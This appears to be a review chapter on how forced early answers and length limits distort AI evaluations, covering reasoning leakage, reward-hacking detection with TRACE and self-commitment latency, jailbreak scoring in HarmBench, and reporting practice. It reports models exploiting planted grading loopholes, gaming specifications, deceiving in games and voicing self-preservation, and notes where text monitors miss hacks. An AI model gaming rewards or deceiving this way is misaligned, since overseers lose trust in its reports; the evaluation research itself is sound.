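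Even when several forced answers along a trace agree, they may not match the answer the model would have reached. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering models by editing explanations of their activations, waited until four forced answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer gave an accuracy of 39.5%. Closing the reasoning at the same point and letting the model write its answer freely gave 49.4%, so the wording used to stop the model changed accuracy by about ten points. Letting the model continue reasoning gave about 53%.

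### Reasoning that carries on after the stop

Wu and colleagues explain part of that difference. Their main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2 on mathematics and programming problems. They let each model finish, then cut its trace at points from 10% to 90% of its length. After cutting, they either closed the reasoning, with or without a fixed answer format (a *hard* interrupt), or asked the model to hurry (a *soft* interrupt).

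After hard interrupts, accuracy rose almost steadily with the amount of reasoning the model had kept. The main exceptions were in competition mathematics and programming, where Magistral did slightly better when interrupted late than when not interrupted. On the harder problems, though, the models often went on reasoning in the answer itself, which Wu and colleagues call *reasoning leakage*. Some answers after early interrupts were up to ten times as long as answers after full reasoning. Requiring a fixed format shortened the mathematics answers but made them less accurate. It had little effect on programming answers, because the models reasoned in code comments instead.

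Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found similar behavior in four models. After the researchers inserted the token that closes the reasoning, a model sometimes kept reasoning and later produced a second closing token. This extra reasoning was longer when the early stop had skipped more of the original reasoning. According to *OS-Pruner* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B consistently gave only a final answer when instructed to, even after a very early cut, while other models made up for the lost reasoning in the answer section.

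When the answer format is free, a model can reason a good deal more before giving its "forced" answer. That answer may fall somewhere between the one it would have given where the trace was cut off and the one it would have reached by finishing naturally. An evaluator can't tell where it falls without checking how much the model wrote first. To learn what the model would have answered at the cut, the evaluator has to fix the format and rule out hidden reasoning.

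Even a polite request to hurry, called a soft interrupt, reduced accuracy by as much as 30% on competition mathematics and programming, though accuracy on easy tasks stayed close to that of full reasoning. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS sometimes closed their reasoning within a few tokens of the request and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this *panic*, which they define as closing the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining context, and attribute up to 80% of the lost performance to it. If an agent takes a harmful shortcut after an evaluator tells it that time is running out, the shortcut may be a response to the message.

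### Why partial reasoning can score below none

*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the steady gains that Wu and colleagues found. Su and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on mathematics, first without a token cap and then with caps of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the usual length. With the 50% cap, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems when it reasoned and 53% when told to answer directly. With the 30% cap, the figures were 7% and 47%. Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning actively misleads models.

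Wu and colleagues ended the reasoning, then gave the model extra room to write an answer. Su and colleagues set a single cap on the whole output and describe no separate step for getting an answer after it. They counted a problem as solved only if the model produced the correct final answer, so a run still reasoning at the cap would normally count as a failure.

If a fifth of the runs finish within the cap and 85% of those are right, accuracy is 17%, even if the partial reasoning never misled the model. Unfinished runs explain some of the scores in *Broken Chains* better than the paper's own explanation does. With caps of 30% and 50%, Gemini solved none of the problems when it had to reason in code comments. A misled model would probably still get a few right, but a model that never reaches its answer gets none.

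Each cap was also a percentage of the usual length for its condition, so the conditions got different numbers of tokens. A long trace cut to half its length usually ends before the answer, while a direct answer has little text to cut. Grok still solved 83% of the problems with a 10% cap. It may have shortened its reasoning, or the cap may have affected it differently, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

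When researchers did close the reasoning and ask for an answer, the model did better with some reasoning than with none. Carlon and colleagues stopped Qwen3-14B at different points on 500 broad academic questions. It answered 50.4% correctly without reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192, compared with 76.8% after full traces. Accuracy fell by about 18 points when they replaced the partial trace with one from another question, so the model was using the trace's content about the question. *Broken Chains* is good evidence that a cap can produce low scores, but weak evidence that partial reasoning makes the model's answer worse. To test whether it does, Su and colleagues would need to close the reasoning at the cap and collect an answer from every run.

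### Comparing stopped traces with finished ones

Carlon and colleagues also show that comparing traces at equal length can mislead. GPT-OSS has low, medium and high effort settings. They noted where a low- or medium-effort run finished, cut the high-effort run on the same question at that length, and took an answer from each. The lower-effort answers were more accurate by 14.5 to 26.3 points across eight comparisons.

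At a fixed cut of 512 tokens, the largest part of the lower-effort runs' advantage in all eight comparisons came from pairs in which the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. These pairs added between 3.4 and 15.8 points, while pairs in which both runs were still going contributed between −1.0 and 3.2 points. The advantage therefore doesn't show that low effort leads to better reasoning per token, because it came largely from comparing lower-effort runs that had stopped on their own with an answer to high-effort runs that the researchers had cut off partway. When high-effort runs were allowed to finish, they could be more accurate.

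Evaluators would make the same mistake in a safety evaluation if they compared one model's completed refusals with another model's forced answers and called the difference a difference in safety. They can avoid it by reporting separately how many runs finished with each outcome before the limit and what the unfinished runs produced when stopped.

The runs that are still going at a late cut are also a selected group. In Carlon and colleagues' tests, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's traces on graduate science questions were still going after 8,192 tokens. *Conserved Verdicts* separates the effect of selection from changes in the answers:

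change in accuracy among unfinished runs = change within the same runs + change in which runs remain.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, forced-answer accuracy among unfinished runs fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The runs that kept reasoning became 8.5 points more accurate, but easier problems finished and left the group, which lowered its accuracy by 16.8 points. If forced answers become more harmful at later cuts, an evaluator therefore has to follow the same runs from one cut to the next before attributing the change to the extra reasoning.

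### Answers taken from the last line

A forced answer may also repeat whatever the model wrote last. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to grade-school math problems. Every step was correct, but the final line stated a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-3B repeated that wrong answer 63% of the time, Mistral-7B 98%, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B 1%.

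When Garcia instead corrupted the steps but left a correct final line, Qwen 2.5-3B still got 95% of the problems right. In one test, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it came in a header before the question.

Garcia mainly criticizes a common test of faithfulness, in which researchers corrupt part of a chain of thought and treat a drop in accuracy as a sign that the part mattered. For Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting the last third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 points when the solution ended with "The answer is" and a number. With that line removed, the drop was only 4 points, so the test had mostly detected the sentence that stated the answer.

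Most of these solutions were complete and written by someone else, although Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong last line about as often (69%) in solutions it had written itself. The closest test on unfinished reasoning comes from *Conserved Verdicts*. At 90 points where a model's forced answer was correct, the researchers inserted a sentence saying that it had made an error and that the answer should be a different, wrong number. They then compared the two ways of finishing:

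| After the misleading sentence | Correct answer | The inserted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 32.2% | 64.4% |
| Natural continuation | 93.6% | 5.0% |

Without the inserted sentence, 94.4% of continuations from the same points ended correctly. The sentence therefore changed most of the forced answers but almost none of the final ones, because the model went back and checked. Reasoning traces contain many tentative statements, and an evaluator may cut the trace just after one. If an agent writes that it could delete the log, and the evaluator forces an action there, the agent may delete it even though it would have rejected the idea two sentences later. Nobody has tested this for harmful actions, and Garcia's results suggest that larger models may be less prone to it.

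### Using forced answers to find shortcuts

A forced early answer doesn't need to match the model's natural answer when an evaluator is testing whether the model exploited a loophole in its training reward. A model that does this can write a plausible solution that has nothing to do with how it got the answer. If the answer came from the loophole, the model should be able to give it without most of the reasoning, and forcing an early answer tests this directly.

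Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned this idea into a method called TRACE. It has five steps:

1. Take a finished response and cut its reasoning at several percentages of its length.
2. At each cut, close the reasoning and make the model answer. In mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers per cut.
3. Score the answers with the same reward the model was trained on, including any loophole, and take the average.
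4. Plot the average reward against the percentage of reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.
5. Compare the area with the average for the same model before reward training. Flag the response if its area is larger.

Suppose the cuts are at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A response that uses a shortcut might earn average rewards of 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, while an honest one earns 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. If we join the points with straight lines, the areas under the lines are 0.93 and 0.28.

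Wang and colleagues tested TRACE on models they had trained to exploit planted loopholes. In one loophole, the correct answer to a mathematics problem was disguised in the prompt as the problem's ID number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number, and models learned to write an ordinary solution and put a minus sign in front of the result. Such a trace contained almost nothing for a text monitor to detect, but answers forced at early cuts were already negative. For programming problems, the loopholes were a solution in the prompt and a grader that accepted any program containing the word "else".

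When Qwen2.5-3B had learned to use the disguised answers, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 at picking out the hacked responses, while a 72-billion-parameter text monitor leveled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE's F1 stayed at 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor's stayed below 0.1. TRACE could also help find a loophole nobody had noticed. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by score and gave both to a language model, which identified the problem IDs as the leak. The monitors were older Qwen2.5 models, so a current monitor might narrow the gap.

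A high TRACE score does not prove that a model cheated, because performative reasoning on an easy recall question gives the same early plateau. Wang and colleagues say the method is better suited to problems a model has to work out than to multiple-choice questions, where the model can guess. The comparison with the earlier model also fails if that model was already using the loophole. If developers penalized high scores during training, the researchers expect that the model would learn to reveal the hack only after its full reasoning.

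Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, removed the need for a reward. They compare each forced answer with the model's own final answer, right or wrong. If *c*(*t*) is the share of forced answers after *t* tokens that match it, and *T* is the length of the full trace, the latency is

the smallest *t* ÷ *T* at which *c*(*t*) is at least 0.8.

In one experiment, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-3B attempted 50 grade-school mathematics problems, once normally and once with the correct answer added as a hint. Each trace was cut every 30 tokens, and five forced answers were sampled at each cut. The median latency was 0.73 without the hint and 0.03 with it. Latency distinguished the two kinds of trace with an AUROC of 0.878, or 0.931 on the 40 problems that the model got right both times.

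The hint stayed in the prompt while the researchers forced the answers, so the model could copy it. The test therefore shows that the method can detect when a model uses an available answer, but not that it would catch a model that had learned to cheat in training. On the four problems where the hinted model ended up with a wrong answer, its trace usually looked like honest reasoning.

TRACE is the easier of the two to adapt to an unfinished run, because an evaluator with the reward function can plot the curve up to the point where the run stops. A reward that is already high after the first few hundred tokens of a hard problem would be suspicious. Self-commitment latency requires the model's final answer, so the evaluator would have to finish the run first.

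### The missing test for safety decisions

No published study appears to compare forced and natural outcomes for safety decisions at each prefix of a reasoning trace. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* comes closest, but it has no natural continuations to compare with its responses from partial traces. Its comparison of majority responses covers only no reasoning and full reasoning, and a majority label can hide large changes. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time when it answers immediately and 45% of the time after reasoning, the majority label is "refusal" in both cases.

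The missing experiment would be fairly simple with an open-weight model. Researchers would choose requests and agent tasks on which the model sometimes does harm and sometimes doesn't, since any two methods would agree on prompts with only one outcome. They would cut the traces at fixed token counts, because a real evaluator doesn't know what percentage of a trace has been written. From each prefix, they would run the model 100 times in each of three ways: letting it continue naturally, ending the reasoning and letting it answer freely, and ending the reasoning and forcing a fixed answer format or an immediate tool call. The same judge would label every outcome. The natural runs would need a length limit high enough for almost all of them to finish.

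For each prefix *i*, the quantity of interest is

*d*ᵢ = harm rate when forced − harm rate when continued.

The average of *d*ᵢ shows whether forced answers bias the overall harm rate. The spread of *d*ᵢ shows how large the errors are for individual runs, which could be large even if the average is zero.

Chance also produces differences. If the model is equally likely to give either answer from a prefix, two sets of 100 runs would differ by about 6 percentage points on average even if forcing had no effect. The researchers would have to subtract this noise before reporting the spread. They should also treat prefixes from the same prompt as related, and include some prefixes that end just after the model has mentioned a harmful option, because that is where the last line is most likely to sway a forced answer.

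Forcing an agent to make a tool call reveals only its next action. To see what the agent does after that, the researchers would have to let the run continue, with working tools and the model free to reason again.

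## How limits on length change measured safety, and what evaluators do about it

A limit on length can change a safety score in two ways. It can end runs before they reach an outcome, so that the score depends partly on where the evaluator set the limit. It can also change what the model does in runs that finish, because a model may decide differently with room for 16,000 tokens of reasoning than with room for 2,000. A hard cap that the model does not know about has only the first effect, while an effort setting or a budget mentioned in the prompt can have both.

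### Response length in jailbreak tests

Researchers noticed the first effect before reasoning models were common. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created *HarmBench* to standardize jailbreak tests, which measure how often an attack gets a model to comply with a harmful request. They used 510 harmful behaviors to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses. Earlier papers had let models write responses of different lengths. This alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, which made comparisons between papers "effectively meaningless". Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length at 512 tokens, which was enough for their metric to stabilize.

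The 30% figure applies to scorers that count an attack as successful if the response contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. With greedy decoding, which HarmBench uses, a shorter response is the start of the longer one. Cutting a response short can remove a refusal phrase but cannot add one, so a lower limit can only raise the attack success rate. A judge that looks for harmful content will usually undercount successful attacks when responses are cut short. HarmBench checks its classifiers on responses in which the model refuses at first and then does what the user asked, and a low enough limit would leave only the refusal to be judged.

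A reasoning model may use up a 512-token limit before its answer begins, leaving an empty response. Phrase matching would count that as a successful attack, because it contains no refusal phrase. A judge that looks for harmful content would count it as safe.

These two kinds of scorer can disagree widely even when no responses are empty. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. Attacks that translated the request into a less common language, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to phrase matching and 2.7% according to a Qwen3 judge with a detailed scoring guide. One of the models had often just translated the request back into English.

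A limit on the number of attempts also affects the score, because a rare harmful response is more likely to turn up in a larger sample. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 requests without any attack, the Qwen3 judge flagged no responses as harmful in the main benchmark. After they sent each request 100 times, it flagged at least one response to half of the requests. The true figure may be lower, because some of the 100 responses were incoherent and choosing the worst of 100 gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

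### Caps that differ between studies and models

Recent studies still use very different length limits. Nguyen and colleagues gave two of their models a context window of 2,048 tokens for the prompt and response together. One of their attacks puts 20 example questions and answers before the request, leaving less room for the response than the others do. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* capped traces at 16,384 tokens, and Twist and colleagues allowed 32,768 for the prompt and output combined.

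Some researchers raise the length cap for models that write more. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* did this for two reasoning models and then repeated its check for truncation. One of the models, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, still hit the cap in 8% to 12% of trials on three tests and in 48.5% on a fourth, which checks whether responses obey stated constraints. On that fourth test, cut-off responses passed 45 percentage points less often than complete ones, so the overall pass rate was about 22 points below the rate for complete responses (0.485 × 45). The paper calls the error conservative because it makes the model look worse, and reports plans to rerun the test with a larger budget.

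Giving each model its own cap reduces truncation, but it means comparing models that used different amounts of computation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing all models over the same wide range of budgets and reporting the results as a curve. It found that larger token budgets substantially improved scores in cybersecurity, mathematics and other fields, and that a fixed budget can understate a model's ability more as models advance. A cap that was adequate for last year's model could therefore make this year's model look safer than it is on a dangerous-capability test.

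If the model does not know its limit, one set of long runs is enough to draw such a curve. A run that finished after 12,000 tokens would have ended the same way under a limit of 16,000, and would have been unfinished under a limit of 8,000. Suppose an evaluator gives model A, from the earlier example, a limit of 32,000 tokens and records the length of each of its 200 runs:

| Token limit | Runs that finish | Harmful runs | Harm rate, counting cut-off runs as safe | Cut-off rate |
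|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 120 | 3 | 1.5% | 40% |
| 16,000 | 160 | 8 | 4% | 20% |
| 32,000 | 196 | 18 | 9% | 2% |

The measured harm rate is six times as high in the last row as in the first, although the rows describe the same runs.

### Which unfinished runs a higher limit repairs

A higher limit helps only if the model was still writing when it reached the old one. Twist and colleagues checked this after fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B on chemistry questions. They use *overflow* for traces that reached the limit and *early stopping* for traces in which the model ended its output before closing the reasoning block. The training examples had no reasoning block in the first two rows of the table and had reasoning written by GPT-5-mini in the third.

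| Training examples | Test | All truncated traces | Overflow | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning block | Chemistry | 41.8% | 39.8% | 2.0% |
| No reasoning block | GSM8K (mathematics) | 55.1% | 0.4% | 54.7% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5-mini | Chemistry | 77.7% | 12.1% | 65.6% |

An evaluator who saw only the truncation rates for the first two rows might raise the length limit for both tests. This could fix nearly all the truncated traces on chemistry, but it would fix almost none on GSM8K, because there the model had already produced the token that ends its output. The researchers used greedy decoding, so rerunning the model with a higher limit would produce the same early stop. Some traces that overflowed the old limit may also overflow the new one, since a model stuck in a loop will fill any limit.

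Models without further fine-tuning also leave traces unfinished. In the same study, the original Qwen3-8B failed to complete its reasoning on 27.0% of chemistry questions. It answered 28.9% of all the questions correctly, but 39.6% of those on which it completed its reasoning. Scoring every truncated trace as zero would give the lower figure (0.73 × 39.6% = 28.9%). Neither figure shows how well the model would have done with a higher length limit, because the questions it did not finish may have been harder.

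A low score can also lead a developer to misdiagnose a model. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a test of a newly trained model with thinking switched on and a cap of 512 tokens. The cap cut off the reasoning before the answer, and the low score made the model look broken. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, thinking switched off and a stricter method of finding the answer, the model scored 90.5%, against 89.5% for the model it started from. Verma treats the one-point difference as noise. Because the second test changed three settings, it does not show how much of the recovery came from the higher cap.

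Models that judge safety can also run out of tokens. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested three reasoning models as judges of input safety, with a cap of 16 tokens. Each model used all 16 on hidden reasoning and returned nothing in 100 out of 100 trials. The paper's system recorded a missing verdict as unsafe, but a system that recorded it as safe would have let every harmful input through. With 500 tokens, the models' classifications were nearly perfect.

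### When a model with more room behaves differently

Even if every run finishes, a change in the amount of reasoning can reverse a comparison between two models. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model and tested it on competition mathematics. Training appeared to raise the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7% without thinking, but accuracy with thinking was 45.8% before training and 22.2% after.

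More reasoning can also make a model's behavior safer or less safe. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) gave models a choice between an honest option and a deceptive one. When forced to answer immediately, the models favored the honest option about 80% of the time. They were significantly more likely to choose it if they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally made them more honest. In this test, a forced early answer would overstate how often the models deceive when allowed to reason.

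In the same study, raters who had only the reasoning text correctly identified about 97% of the traces that would end in honest advice, but only about 53% of those that would end in deceptive advice, even after reading nearly 1,000 words. The model's confidence in its recommendation was above 0.9 throughout the tests, so the poor results do not simply reflect a choice that was still open.

More reasoning can also help a model notice that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the information behind a harmful request across a long text, so the model had to piece together its purpose. Higher reasoning effort made GPT-OSS-120B safer at every text length, although the gains diminished. The improvement was larger when the pieces were harder to put together. The paper presents this as evidence that the reasoning budget matters for this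 kind of attack, but does not claim that it holds for all models.

More reasoning can instead increase harmful behavior when the harmful act is itself a clever solution. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models exploited loopholes in a task at different reasoning settings. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the low setting was 2,480 reasoning tokens and the high setting was 16,000. All six models exploited loopholes more often at the high setting than at the low one, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models, however, had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning. The effect also varied by task. In a sales scenario, more reasoning made the Claude models exploit loopholes less often, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often.

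*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more inclination towards self-preservation when it reasoned longer, usually as a wish to keep helping users. This is weaker evidence of danger than an increase in harmful acts would be. In the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues, statements about self-preservation hardly changed what the models did.

A newer paper, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), tested six models at their default setting and at high effort. High effort raised the overall score of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points, but all six became worse at handling conflict, which an evaluator looking only at the overall score would have missed. The model gave in to others only at high effort in 66 matched pairs of runs, and only at the default setting in 37.

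One of the six, Kimi K3.1 Pro, wrote 26% more tokens at high effort than at the default setting on tasks that called for initiative, but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. The kind of limit, as well as its size, therefore affects which runs are cut off. A limit of 60 tool calls would tend to cut off default runs, while a token limit would tend to cut off high-effort runs.

*Lies We Can See* (2026) shows both effects of a limit. It had GPT-5-mini play the impostor in a game of deception, and higher effort lowered the model's win rate from 58% to 21% (5 wins in 24 matches). The model kept postponing its attacks until there were no witnesses, which gave the other players time to complete their missions. Three of the five wins came only because the match reached its maximum number of steps. With a different maximum, the impostor might have lost those matches or gone on to attack.

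Whether more reasoning makes a model safer can also depend on who can see it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) used budget forcing to make small open models reason for longer. The models resisted attacks better when their reasoning was hidden, but did consistently worse when an attacker could read it. Longer text gives the model more opportunities to write something it should have withheld. If each 1,000 tokens of visible reasoning had a 1% chance of revealing a secret, independently of the rest, the risk would be about 15% after 16,000 tokens. The harm may therefore already have happened by the time the run hits its limit.

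These studies changed the amount of reasoning in different ways, so a result for one method may not hold for another. Budget forcing interferes with a trace as the model writes it, while an effort setting leaves the model to decide when to stop. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (Balaji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined training a model to keep its reasoning to a length chosen by the user. Reasoning can also be turned off altogether, which in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* left the majority response unchanged on at least 70% of prompts.

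Evaluators cannot correct for the effects of length limits with a general rule such as "longer reasoning is safer". *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* recommends testing models across the full range of reasoning lengths they may use in deployment.

### What official guidance and common practice cover

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide's practices are voluntary and cover choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons says the draft covers agents' budgets for tokens, time and cost, as well as the conditions for stopping agents. It also asks NIST to recognize behavioral safety as a separate area of evaluation. An evaluator who states a budget still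 has to decide how to score a run that exhausts it.

Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, published joint guidance in July 2026. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators report reasoning effort alongside the results, begin with small trial runs, read the transcripts of failed runs, and keep complete logs of both the model under test and any model that acts as judge. An evaluator who followed this advice would probably notice if many runs were cut off. But the guidance does not recommend reporting a cut-off rate, and it has no rule for scoring a run that hits a limit.

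It also excludes the tests for which such a rule matters most to safety: refusal tests, tests of agents, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. For agents, the network refers readers to NIST's draft and to an example protocol from METR, a nonprofit evaluator.

When guidance doesn't cover how to score unfinished runs, the software's default may determine the score. The network names Inspect as a framework that can reduce errors and make results easier to reproduce. By default, Inspect marks runs that hit a limit as incorrect, which suits tests of useful skills but not tests of harmful ones.

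Bouke's audit found that published evaluations often omit the details that would reveal this. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra does better on a related question by comparing how easy two models are to monitor at similar trace lengths. Breaking down harm rates by trace length would show whether long runs are more dangerous than short ones.

### What a report should disclose

Readers need enough detail to recalculate a safety score under their own assumptions about the unfinished runs. Some of the items below follow published recommendations or findings, and others are inferences from the problems that unfinished runs cause.

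| Item | Basis |
|---|---|
| Limits on tokens, time, steps and attempts | Mazeika and colleagues for response length; Nguyen and colleagues for attempts; inference for time and steps |
| Whether the token limit covers the reasoning as well as the answer | Inference from empty responses |
| Reasoning effort | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Whether the model knew its limit | Bouke's audit |
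| Cut-off rate for each model and test | *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*; Verma recommends checking it |
| Number of runs that hit the limit and number that stopped early by themselves | Twist and colleagues |
| Number of runs ended by a crash or a safety classifier | Inference from the different labels that services and software use |
| Scoring rule for unfinished runs, with the lowest and highest possible harm rates | Inference from Manski's bounds |
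| Results at several limits, the same for every model | *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* |
| The judge's token limit and its number of missing verdicts | Inference from the empty verdicts in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* |
| Whether the evaluator saved the exact tokens, random seeds and state of the environment | Inference from what resampling and replay require |

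Evaluators can report most of this briefly. For model A, they could write: "We ran the model 200 times at high effort, with a limit of 16,000 tokens for reasoning and answer combined. We did not tell the model the limit. Eight runs ended in harm, 152 ended harmlessly and 40 hit the limit. No run stopped early on its own. The harm rate would be 4% if all 40 had ended harmlessly and 24% if all 40 had ended in harm."
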